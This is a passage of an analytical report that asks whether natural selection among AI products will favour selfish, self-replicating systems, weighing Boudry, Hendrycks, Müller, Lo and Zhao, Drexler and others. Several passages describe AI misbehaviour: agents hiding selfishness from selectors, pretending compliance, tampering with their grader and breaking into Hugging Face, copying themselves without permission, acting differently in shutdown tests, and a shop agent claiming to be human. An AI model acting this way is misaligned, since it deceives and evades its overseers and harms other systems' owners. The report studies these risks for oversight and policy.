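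Cowen wanted any such model to include two facts. At least in the early days, people will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, just as they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. People can also write contracts that reward an AI for good results, as they do with human employees. An AI that shirked altogether would lose its investors and so leave fewer successors.

Both facts belong in a model, but neither settles the matter, since the flattering GPT-4o pleased its test users too.

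### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems meet the minimal conditions for selection, but they deny that this tells us much about what will evolve. They rely on Godfrey-Smith, who arranged evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" in a 2009 book. A population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how closely copies resemble their originals, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on accident. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but do not mutate. Empires are another because they grow at different rates but have no offspring.

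On the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss, AI products lie a long way from a typical population of animals:

| | Typical animal population | AI products |
|---|---|---|
| Where traits come from | One or two parents | Many earlier products, including competitors' |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often a complete redesign |
| Source of new variants | Mutation and recombination | Largely engineers who can predict some of the effects |
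| What decides which variants reproduce | Survival and mating in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders who select deliberately, then discussed "unconscious" selection by people who merely keep their favourite animals, and then turned to selection in nature. Selection occurs whether or not a breeder intends it, but the breeder's intentions greatly affect the result.

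Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the minimal definition, which covers breeding, to show that AI systems are under natural selection. He then predicts that they will be selfish, but there is good reason to expect selfishness only from *blind* natural selection, where nobody chooses which variants spread. Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignored the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting how AI systems will behave.

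Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their main example. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and an owner whose dog attacks people will often kill it or keep it from breeding. Other breeders wanted fighting dogs and produced pit bull terriers. Boudry and Friederich find it gratuitous to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into copying them by building floppy ears, because people's taste for floppy ears already explains why the genes get copied.

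None of this rescues premise 2, since the ears did spread by selection. But dogs and wheat, which never came to resist the harvest, show that selection need not produce a drive to survive or dominate. Hendrycks could answer that an AI system clever enough to know the breeder's criteria would hide its selfishness until the selection was over. Boudry and Friederich point out that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They are right about that, but the system could have become selfish in another way, for example by learning from human text or by planning toward an open-ended goal. They leave such routes aside because these don't involve natural selection.

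They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that keeps whichever AI systems kill most effectively has domesticated them in the sense that it controls their reproduction. Control also comes in degrees. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often call their domestication incomplete. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) find in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that none of the many existing definitions reliably separates domestic populations from others. Calling AI "domesticated" therefore does not specify how much control people have.

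### Airliners and reactors

A single breeder can insist on gentle dogs, but no one controls a market, so competing companies might together produce something dangerous that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond to this objection by citing two technologies that became safer under competition.

Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a crash can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that competing suppliers would lower safety standards to build cheap reactors quickly.

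Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from both. A reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as losing coolant, whereas a general AI system can do harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. In this respect AI developers are more like farmers before modern genetics, whose crops sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes. Boudry and Friederich conclude that this ignorance makes AI less safe but does not make selection favour selfishness.

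The history does show that competition need not erode safety. But a plane crash is public, investigators trace its cause, and the airline pays. Support software that wastes ten minutes of each customer's evening produces no public event to investigate. Boudry and Friederich make their conclusion conditional on consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability laws, and all three would be weak for the support software.

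### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, divides the possibilities in much the same way. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. According to the paper, selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, in Tierra, a digital world where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

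Müller and colleagues doubt that the breeder scenario is stable. Farmers select cows for milk and dogs for fur colour, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that lets people control other species. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

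Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and that these now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. The example shows that ability does not bring a desire for dominance. It is weaker evidence about general models, because nothing a chess program learns would help it copy itself to another machine, whereas a better coding model is also better at breaking into servers. If something other than its ability gave such a model a motive to escape, it would be more likely to succeed.

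The two sides also disagree about how to classify present methods. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, a program picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Some changes improve the system's ability to write further versions. Müller and colleagues see such work as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which involve fixing software bugs and solving coding problems, so people still decide which agents leave descendants.

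Many parties select AI systems in a market, and anyone can copy and alter a model whose weights are public. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. A developer may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for engagement, and criminals may select for the ability to carry out attacks. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Their different tastes pulled the breeds in many directions, and he thinks similar variety makes it less likely that one selfish type of AI will win everywhere. He compares selection for engagement to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm is real but comes from the pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution.

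His point about different tastes holds only if tastes differ. Dog owners want herders, hunters and lapdogs, but companies in quite different trades nearly all want to lower costs and keep their customers, so their choices may add up to one strong pressure.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry accepts that AI systems would be hard to eliminate if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves with no human supervision. Imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He points out that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. One reader of the essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so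 feral AI might also keep much of its docility.

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026, along with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage.

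Boudry responded that dog breeders judged their dogs by behaviour and appearance for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also thinks the precautionary principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

The comparison with dog breeding understates the problem of rare failures, which is much larger for a widely used AI service than for a breeder with one unpredictable dog. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that does ten million jobs a day would fail about 30,000 times a day.

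Boudry also argues that a deployed language model has no interest in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is true of a single running copy but not of versions and products. Developers keep the ones that users like, and a user may like an answer because it is false.

AI systems may not need to be selfish in any ordinary sense to spread at people's expense. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that the rabies virus manipulates animals much cleverer than itself. The centre adds that people and AI systems draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later take some that people need. It could do this without intelligence or malice, but only if nobody stopped it from replicating.

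### A model in which helping people pays

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published the kind of model Cowen had asked for. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, they analyse when natural selection would favour AI behaviour that benefits people. Their unit is an *instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that runs one copy of an AI model. A *lineage* is a set of instances that inherit the same policy, such as one company's model family. A *generation* is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year.

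Lo and Zhao call an instance's behaviour self-directed if it spends everything it earns on financing more instances, and aligned if it gives up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to people. No instance in the model reasons about people or wants anything. The inherited trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that behave in the aligned way.

In a normal generation, each self-directed instance leaves m successors and each aligned one leaves m(1 − c). If every generation were normal and people did nothing in response, the self-directed lineages would eventually outnumber the aligned ones.

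Instances of one lineage share weights, data centres and suppliers, so they can all fail together. This happens with probability p in each generation. The lineage can then restore h_A successors per instance by its own means, and people can add h_H for each instance they choose to help. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help, from random at s = 1/2 to free of mistakes at s = 1.

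Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a lineage that almost dies out once may never catch up. Selection therefore favours the f with the highest average *logarithm* of growth:

p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

The first part describes failures, when a larger f is an advantage, and the second describes normal times, when it is a disadvantage. Suppose that m is 2, helping carries a 10% penalty, people direct their help perfectly (h_H = 1), and the AI cannot restore itself. A failure occurs once every twenty generations on average. The table shows four lineages over twenty generations with exactly one failure.

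| Aligned share | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a failure | Instances at the end, per starting instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.1 | about 43,000 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.5 | about 99,000 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.0 | about 71,000 |

The wholly selfish lineage leads until the failure and then disappears. The half-aligned lineage does best because its aligned instances put it at only a small disadvantage in each normal generation and allow it to survive when everything fails at once.

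In general, the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term subtracts for help that people give to self-directed instances by mistake, and the last for the AI's ability to restore itself. If people direct their help with 90% accuracy, f* in the example falls from 50% to 38%. If the AI can also restore a fifth as much as people can, it falls to 14%.

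With a 5% chance of failure, a lineage that depends entirely on people will help them only if people's accuracy exceeds 74%. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the AI can restore 53% as much as people can. With a 2% chance of failure, the accuracy threshold rises to 86% and the restoration threshold falls to 20%. Making people richer in general is no substitute for targeting, because competing lineages share the benefit without contributing to it.

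People can also reward helpful instances in normal times. If the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours lineages that always help. At 90% accuracy and a 10% cost, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal earnings is enough. This case is closest to an ordinary market for services, where customers pay for help when they get it. It is also better for the defender than the insurance mechanism.

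### How the incentive wears away

Suppose people can restore 1,000 instances after a failure and never misdirect their help, while the AI can restore a tenth of its instances by itself. With 1,000 instances and the other numbers as before, selection favours an aligned share of about 41%. With 4,000 instances, each gets less help and the share drops to 12%. Above roughly 5,300, it is zero. The technology and people's judgement are the same in all three cases. Lo and Zhao show that this dilution permanently removes alignment if the AI population can keep growing without human help.

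A lineage might also put effort into restoring itself. Once a unit of that effort protects the lineage more than a unit put into helping people, selection abruptly shifts to favoring lineages that don't help people at all.

People can undermine the arrangement too. Checking which AI systems deserve help takes effort, but everyone benefits from it. In Lo and Zhao's model, checking dies out if those who check get no more of the benefit than those who don't. If they keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can last, but only if enough people already do it. The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, so taken literally, the decline would take generations. Companies could stop checking much faster if those that pay for audits lose business to those that don't.

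Even a lasting incentive may be too weak. In the part of the model that covers the human population, AI systems could keep providing a little help while the population still declined. People came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 simulated histories that began from the same conditions, and whether they did depended on when failures happened to occur.

Direct control over replication, which breeders have, can also reward pretence. Suppose people cut the replication of any instance they judge to be self-directed, but misjudge one in ten. Honest compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10%, a convincing pretence by 15%, and copying itself beyond people's reach by 20%. Honest compliance then wins only if the cut is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller cut does not deter self-direction, and a larger one slows wrongly judged honest instances so much that pretending becomes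 the better strategy. If controls end and people then help at random, an aligned lineage whose help to people reduces its growth by 5% shrinks, relative to a selfish one, to about 8% of its former size within fifty generations.

Lo and Zhao connect this to an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident, which became known after the July exchange in PNAS, weakens but does not refute Boudry's claim that AI has been under total domestication for its whole history. OpenAI lost control of what its agents did, but going feral would also require unauthorised copies that differ from one another and pass on those differences.

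The model depends on several strong assumptions, including that instances of a lineage choose their behaviour independently. If they all acted alike, a mixture would have no advantage, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. Lo and Zhao also assume that self-directed activity harms people, without deriving this from any economic process. Nobody knows realistic values for p, c or s, and Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. The model also leaves out the companies that build and deploy AI, which do most of the selecting today.

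### Breeders who are under pressure themselves

When companies are included, the people who restore an AI service after a failure are the staff of the firm that owns it, and they will first restore whatever earns the most. Accuracy then depends on how closely revenue follows benefit to users. In the simulated arithmetic market that paid the same for right and wrong answers, revenue did not depend on benefit, and correct answers nearly disappeared, much as the model predicts when s is 1/2.

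A dog breeder who likes gentle dogs can keep breeding them at a loss for a lifetime, but a company can keep making the software it prefers at a loss only until its savings run out. If prolonged conversations bring in more money, the firms that refuse to prolong them may shrink, leaving the selection to firms that did not object.

Boudry's comparison with tobacco is useful because a regulator can fine a company for its choices but cannot fine a virus. It is less reassuring, though, because cigarettes spread around the world under complete human control and still killed many of the people who bought them.

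More testing will not help if firms test for the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. When the measure of "best" is wrong, generating more variants brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection by real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. The same should apply to a company that judges prompts by its cancellation rate and tests twenty a week instead of two.

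Domestication by firms should work best when the buyer bears the consequences of a service's mistakes, and worst when someone else does. A law firm that rents a translation service for contracts suffers from any errors itself, so it has a reason to check the work and to leave if the quality drops. By contrast, when an online shop buys support software, its customers have to use it, and the shop may never learn whether it helped them.

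### Measuring the loss of control

The line between breeder and ecosystem would be more useful if regulators could tell when a system had crossed it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing five properties of the whole system around a model. The table applies them to the translator, the laptop-buying agent if the school district renews it monthly, and an imagined agent that rents its own servers.

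| | Translator | Laptop buyer | Agent that rents servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | No | Only for the current job | Yes |
| Keeps inheritable material | Prompt and glossary | Prompt and last month's notes | Its prompt, memory and code |
| Produces variation | Engineers edit it | Engineers edit it, and it rewrites its notes | It rewrites its own code |
| Faces selection | Customers renew or cancel | The district renews or cancels | Copies last if they can pay for servers or avoid detection |
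| Can act on its surroundings | It only returns text | Buyer accounts and a payment card | Cloud accounts and a command line |

The three columns differ in who makes the copies and the changes, from people doing all of it in the first column to the agent doing it in the last. Counting properties would do little to distinguish the columns, because inheritable material, variation and selection appear in all three, as they would for almost any commercial software.

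Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the ancestry of every prompt, memory, tool library and merged model. Before release, developers would also have to set explicit limits, such as barring agents from renting cloud servers without a person involved or deploying themselves unsupervised, and give each variant a signature that the developer can revoke. Müller and colleagues also want to restrict replication and to treat model variants as genetic material.

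Most of these limits are prohibitions, which an agent either breaks or does not, so they would give little early warning. Regulators could track measures based on the quantities in Lo and Zhao's model over time. Rana and Singh already ask for shutdown tests, and a company could extend one to roughly estimate the AI's ability to restore itself by switching a service off, telling its staff not to intervene, and recording how much of the service comes back. Auditors could approximate s by checking a sample of products that buyers judged helpful to see how often the buyers were right. Lineage records would show what share of running copies a named person had authorised.

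These figures would be hard to get for models with public weights, since nobody has a list of the copies. Also, an agent that recognised a shutdown test might behave differently during a real shutdown.

Where available, the figures would show whether people still controlled reproduction, but not whether people were using that control well. The wrapper that spreads by sending reminders would pass every test, because a person authorised each copy. Somebody would have to record how each version affects its users to detect the problem.

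## Whether competition leaves services bounded

People can control exactly which AI products multiply and still choose products with open-ended goals. The support company in the earlier example did this when it turned its translator into an agent meant to keep customers. If such agents earn more than bounded services, competitors will have to build them too, and premise 3 fails.

### Why buyers might not want open-ended agents

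Drexler argues that buyers want results, such as a proved theorem or a well-designed spacecraft, and that no single result requires every ability. An all-purpose agent that improves itself would have to combine the abilities of all the separate services, and the means to develop new ones, in one system, so he expects it to be harder to build and no more useful. With separate services, a buyer can also test each part or use one system to look for faults in another's proposals.

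He thought somebody would probably build such an agent unless others prevented it, because many people dream of doing so and good AI services would make it easier. But he claimed that military and economic competition do not require building one.

Drexler also argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, so a leader who is short of time can quickly pick one. People can also plan fast responses slowly, in advance. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler therefore thinks that as people hand over higher-level decisions, the risks grow and the benefits shrink. He expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps by more powerful people who no longer trust them.

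That exception could matter a great deal in a company, because shareholders can dismiss a chief executive. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argued that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the advice of one AI or the way another carries it out. The separate systems may then merge into one that both decides and acts, possibly with the goal "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that such a merger would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. They disagree about how strong the pressure to merge the systems would be.

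### The cost of waiting for people

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern explains where the pressure comes from in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them, whereas an agent AI acts by itself. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, removing them makes it 1/(1 − h) times as fast. A trading firm whose staff cause half the delay could trade twice as fast without them, a decisive advantage in that business.

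The competitive pressure to remove people from strategic decisions depends on how long a strategy takes to carry out. Suppose a company's board takes two days each quarter to choose a plan that takes 88 days to carry out. Removing the board would save about 2% of the time. But if AI cuts the 88 days to two, the board accounts for half of the cycle, and a competitor without one could go through twice as many plans. Drexler's argument therefore works best where carrying out a strategy remains slow, for instance because the company has to build factories or win over customers. He suggests that people could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, but the more flexibility they allow, the less their approval limits what the AI does.

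People may also make the results worse. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program but still helped by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People who seldom need to overrule a machine also lose the skill to do it well, so the person a company keeps in charge may approve everything.

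Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives examples. AlphaGo, for example, reached professional strength at Go by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

This argument weakens the idea of a purely passive tool more than it weakens premise 3. AlphaGo's games end, and the protein service in the earlier example could choose its own simulations and still stop on Friday. Drexler's services include agents with stable, bounded tasks, so he can accept most of what Gwern says about the value of action.

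Gwern also questions whether Google Maps, a standard example of a tool, is one. Google presumably tests versions of it to increase use. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, and data about the new traffic goes back to Google. Gwern therefore says it may be a "secret agent" with a hidden goal. In this report's terms, each route request is still a bounded task, and the pressure for more use comes from Google's choice among versions, as with the video recommender.

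### One system or many

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection when he summarised Drexler's report in 2019. In vision and language, training one network on a whole task had worked better than dividing the task into stages that people designed. Shah expected separate services to come first because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them later. Drexler replied by email that integrated agents seem simpler only because their mechanisms are hidden.

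The spread of general models has mostly proved Shah right about integration. But he treated whether an integrated system would pursue long-term goals as a separate question, and thought it reasonable to predict that such systems would still specialise in bounded tasks. In the comments on his summary, Wei Dai asked why somebody couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. Shah answered that Drexler would probably not count this as the dangerous kind of agent, since its goal depends on what the user asks for. Companies now build agents much as Wei Dai described, except that the same model often does both jobs.

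In *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a service could handle a task with few precedents, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge, and even learn as it works, while still providing a service. Alexander also imagined a service that studies how people have obtained paperclips in the past and suggests plans that improve production by 10%. He thought somebody would eventually build an open-ended agent if it could do much better. He added that Drexler disagreed and that he did not understand why. Drexler's position makes sense if the buyer can get the same improvement by ordering a fixed number of paperclips from an equally capable service.

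After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged that language models combine broad abilities in a single system, which considerably weakened his argument that general agents are too complex to be worthwhile. Such agents now looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent is worth more than a team of task-focused ones, and he pointed out that general models are easy to adapt to narrow roles.

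### Longer tasks, wider permissions and open-ended mandates

If an agent's goal depends on what the user asks for, so does premise 3. The school district in the earlier example could expand its laptop agent's job by giving it a year instead of 30 days, letting it sign contracts and use the district's main bank account, or replacing the order for 400 laptops with an instruction to keep improving the district's technology.

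These changes have different effects on the incentive to gather resources. In the earlier formula, a second computer is worth getting if its daily benefit b, times the T days left, exceeds its cost c. A longer task raises T, so more preparation is worthwhile, but T still falls to zero by the deadline. Wider permissions can lower c, because an agent with a bank account can rent a computer more easily. They also increase the damage a mistake can do. Only the open-ended instruction removes the limit on T, so only that change clearly breaks premise 3.

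An economy could therefore move to agents that run for a year and hold bank accounts, and still consist of task-bounded services. Those services would not necessarily be safe, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had only the task of passing an evaluation.

Much of the recent progress has been in doing longer and harder jobs. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, about sixteen times as high. Every project on the index is a bounded task, in which a client specifies something and the agent delivers it, so the work needs no open-ended mandate.

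### How people use agents

AI companies now widely sell their models as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to user demand. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, lists products with modes for pursuing a goal, repeating a job in a loop and starting work on a schedule. In the most autonomous setups, an agent takes one job after another from a queue, and a person steps in only when something fails.

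Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how long agents work alone. It used sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to measure how long the agent worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

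Users also gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to supervising the agent as it worked.

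The researchers also sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models:

| What the sample showed | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| Some safeguard appeared to be in place | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| A person was involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person was involved, most complex tasks | 67% |

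On this evidence, people gave agents less freedom in early 2026 than the agents could have handled. That supports Drexler's view that buyers don't automatically hand over control when a system becomes able to take it. People's lower involvement in complex tasks supports Gwern's view, since approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

Models have improved much since then, and the figures cover only one developer. They also provide little information about how broad agents' goals are. A command to edit a file looks the same whether the agent has an afternoon's work or instructions to make as much money as possible, and Anthropic could not link other companies' actions into complete jobs. It found a cluster of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit, with an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but could not tell whether the trades were real. There is therefore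 good evidence that agents work for longer and with less approval, but little about how many have open-ended goals.

### An AI told to run a shop at a profit

The mandate is known for a few public experiments. For *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model's instructions, which Willison quoted in *Project Vend*, described it as the owner of a vending machine whose task was to generate profits and who would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

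This agent's job was to acquire resources. Its prompt told it to make money and made its survival depend on having money, so neither a hidden drive nor instrumental convergence is needed to explain why it pursued money. It did the job badly. Anthropic reported that the agent lost money, claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

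A second phase used newer models and added an AI chief executive, called Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve strategies. According to The Decoder, the shop became profitable and largely stopped having weeks with negative margins. This is a small version of the change Ngo predicted, in which AI takes over both strategy and execution, although the experimenters chose it without being forced to by a competitor.

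Andon Labs then opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the company gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. According to Blooloop, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor, and hired the human staff after interviewing them by phone. It also mishandled work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the company was running shops and cafés without human decision-makers, though people still did the physical work.

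Luna provides a service in Drexler's sense, since it works for a client. But its mandate is not task-bounded, because no amount of profit completes the job. The lease and the $100,000 are only external limits. If ordinary retailers adopted such agents, premise 3 would fail for shopkeeping.

The pressure to adopt autonomous agents combines pressure to delegate work to AI with pressure to remove the bounds on that work. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shop's human manager costs $70,000 a year and an agent costs $10,000. Once the agent's extra mistakes cost less than the $60,000 difference, the owner gains by switching, and competitors will feel strong pressure to switch too. But the owner could keep the agent bounded by ordering it to run the shop for three months with a stock budget of $20,000 and then report. If reading the reports and writing new orders takes the owner two days a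 year, at $300 a day, an open-ended mandate would save only another $600. In this example, competition creates strong pressure to delegate but only weak pressure to remove the bounds.

Short mandates have another drawback. An agent judged on three months' profit may sell off stock cheaply or neglect regular customers, because the damage comes later. To prevent this, the owner must assess the shop's long-term prospects personally or give the agent a longer goal. If the owner renews the mandate every quarter and lets the agent keep its notes, the job may become open-ended anyway, as with the laptop agent.

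Buyers also have more reason to give an agent an open-ended mandate when they simply want money. A hospital wants patients to recover and can specify the work needed, but someone who wants a larger bank balance may not care how the agent earns it and has no natural stopping point. Even if services can provide everything the productive economy needs, as Drexler argues, this demand for open-ended agents would remain.

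### Agents that pay their own costs

Andon Labs supplied Luna's starting capital. In February 2026 a developer using the name Sigil promoted Automaton, an open-source project for agents that pay for the computers they run on. The project describes an automaton as running continuously and needing no human operator, with the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Such an agent has an open-ended task by design and, unlike an ordinary service, must also earn enough to keep running.

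Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, state the condition for supporting itself as

E[R] ≥ C

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is the cost of running it, including model use, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Today's agents typically depend on a person or company to cover C. An agent that covers its own costs may still depend on one hosting account, in which case the host can shut it down however much money it has.

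Qu and colleagues report that agents can earn more than their running costs on a range of benchmark tasks. But in most of these tests an agent gets one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-supporting agent would have to keep finding work, deal with customers and avoid bans on automated accounts. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. According to the agent-written blog samiopenlife, another agent spent $2,370 over 79 days and earned $50, about 2% of its costs, while somebody else was paying. Neither case shows how a typical agent would do, and a launch announcement is not evidence that an agent has supported itself for long.

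Making an agent responsible for its own upkeep may have much the same effect as telling it to earn money. In the simulated environments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents needed energy to keep operating. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and negotiated over opportunities. This does not show that a translation service would start trading, because the experimenters had made resources necessary for the agents' continued operation.

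Premise 3 is therefore more accurate as a claim about most known uses of AI than as a claim about every use that people will pay for. Customers have strong reasons to buy longer work with less supervision, but usually weaker reasons to remove the work's endpoint. The reasons to remove it are stronger when the goal is money itself, and a few developers have already done so.

The exceptions also differ in who receives the earnings. Any profit from Luna's shop belongs to Andon Labs, which can spend it on something other than more shops. A self-funding agent that earns more than its upkeep could spend the entire surplus on more computing power. Such agents might start as a tiny share of AI products, but that share could grow if their returns stayed high enough and nobody stopped them.

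## When selection uses up a surplus and when it does not

Whether a self-funding agent uses up the surplus of a whole economy depends on how far profits fall as the number of agents rises, and on who controls what it has to buy. Premise 4 is that only things under selection for spreading use up a surplus, whereas the objection from markets depends on the claim that such things will use one up. Neither claim follows from the theory of selection alone.

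### Four conditions for a Malthusian outcome

Malthus's feedback between output and numbers runs until nothing is left only if four conditions hold together:

1. Entry is free, so nobody can keep new units out or charge them for coming in.
2. Units multiply whenever the return to a unit exceeds its upkeep.
3. Some input is fixed, so additional units eventually leave less for the others.
4. The gains pay for more units instead of going to people who spend them on other things.

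Without a fixed input, twice as many units would produce twice as much, and the return to each would never fall.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek explains that technology and machines accumulated faster than workers multiplied in the industrial countries, so labour became the scarce input and living standards rose. AI that can do the same work would end that scarcity. Epoch AI expects the key constraints in the long run to be land and energy, which investment cannot expand. Settling space would only postpone the limit. In *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant pointed out that the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population of copies can keep doubling.

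### Where the gains can go

Harsh selection among sellers can drive all their profits to zero without destroying any wealth. Suppose a translated message is worth 40 cents to a shop and costs 1 cent to produce. If rival sellers undercut one another until the price is 1 cent, the weaker ones go bankrupt and the others earn nothing above their costs, but the shop gets the whole surplus of 39 cents on every message.

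Gains can also pass to whoever owns a scarce input. The economist David Ricardo explained the rent of farmland this way. If a good field yields ten more sacks of grain than the worst field in use for the same work, farmers will bid up its rent by about ten sacks. The tenant then earns no more than a farmer on the worst field. Similarly, if a data centre beside a dam saves $5 million a year on electricity, AI companies will bid up the site's rent by as much as $5 million a year, which can make the landowner rich even if the companies are struggling to survive.

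The outcome is Malthusian only when the gains fund more units before buyers or owners can take those gains. An owner who reinvests every dollar of rent in more computing capacity causes the same growth as a self-funding agent, for as long as the owner chooses to keep reinvesting.

### One site, with and without an owner

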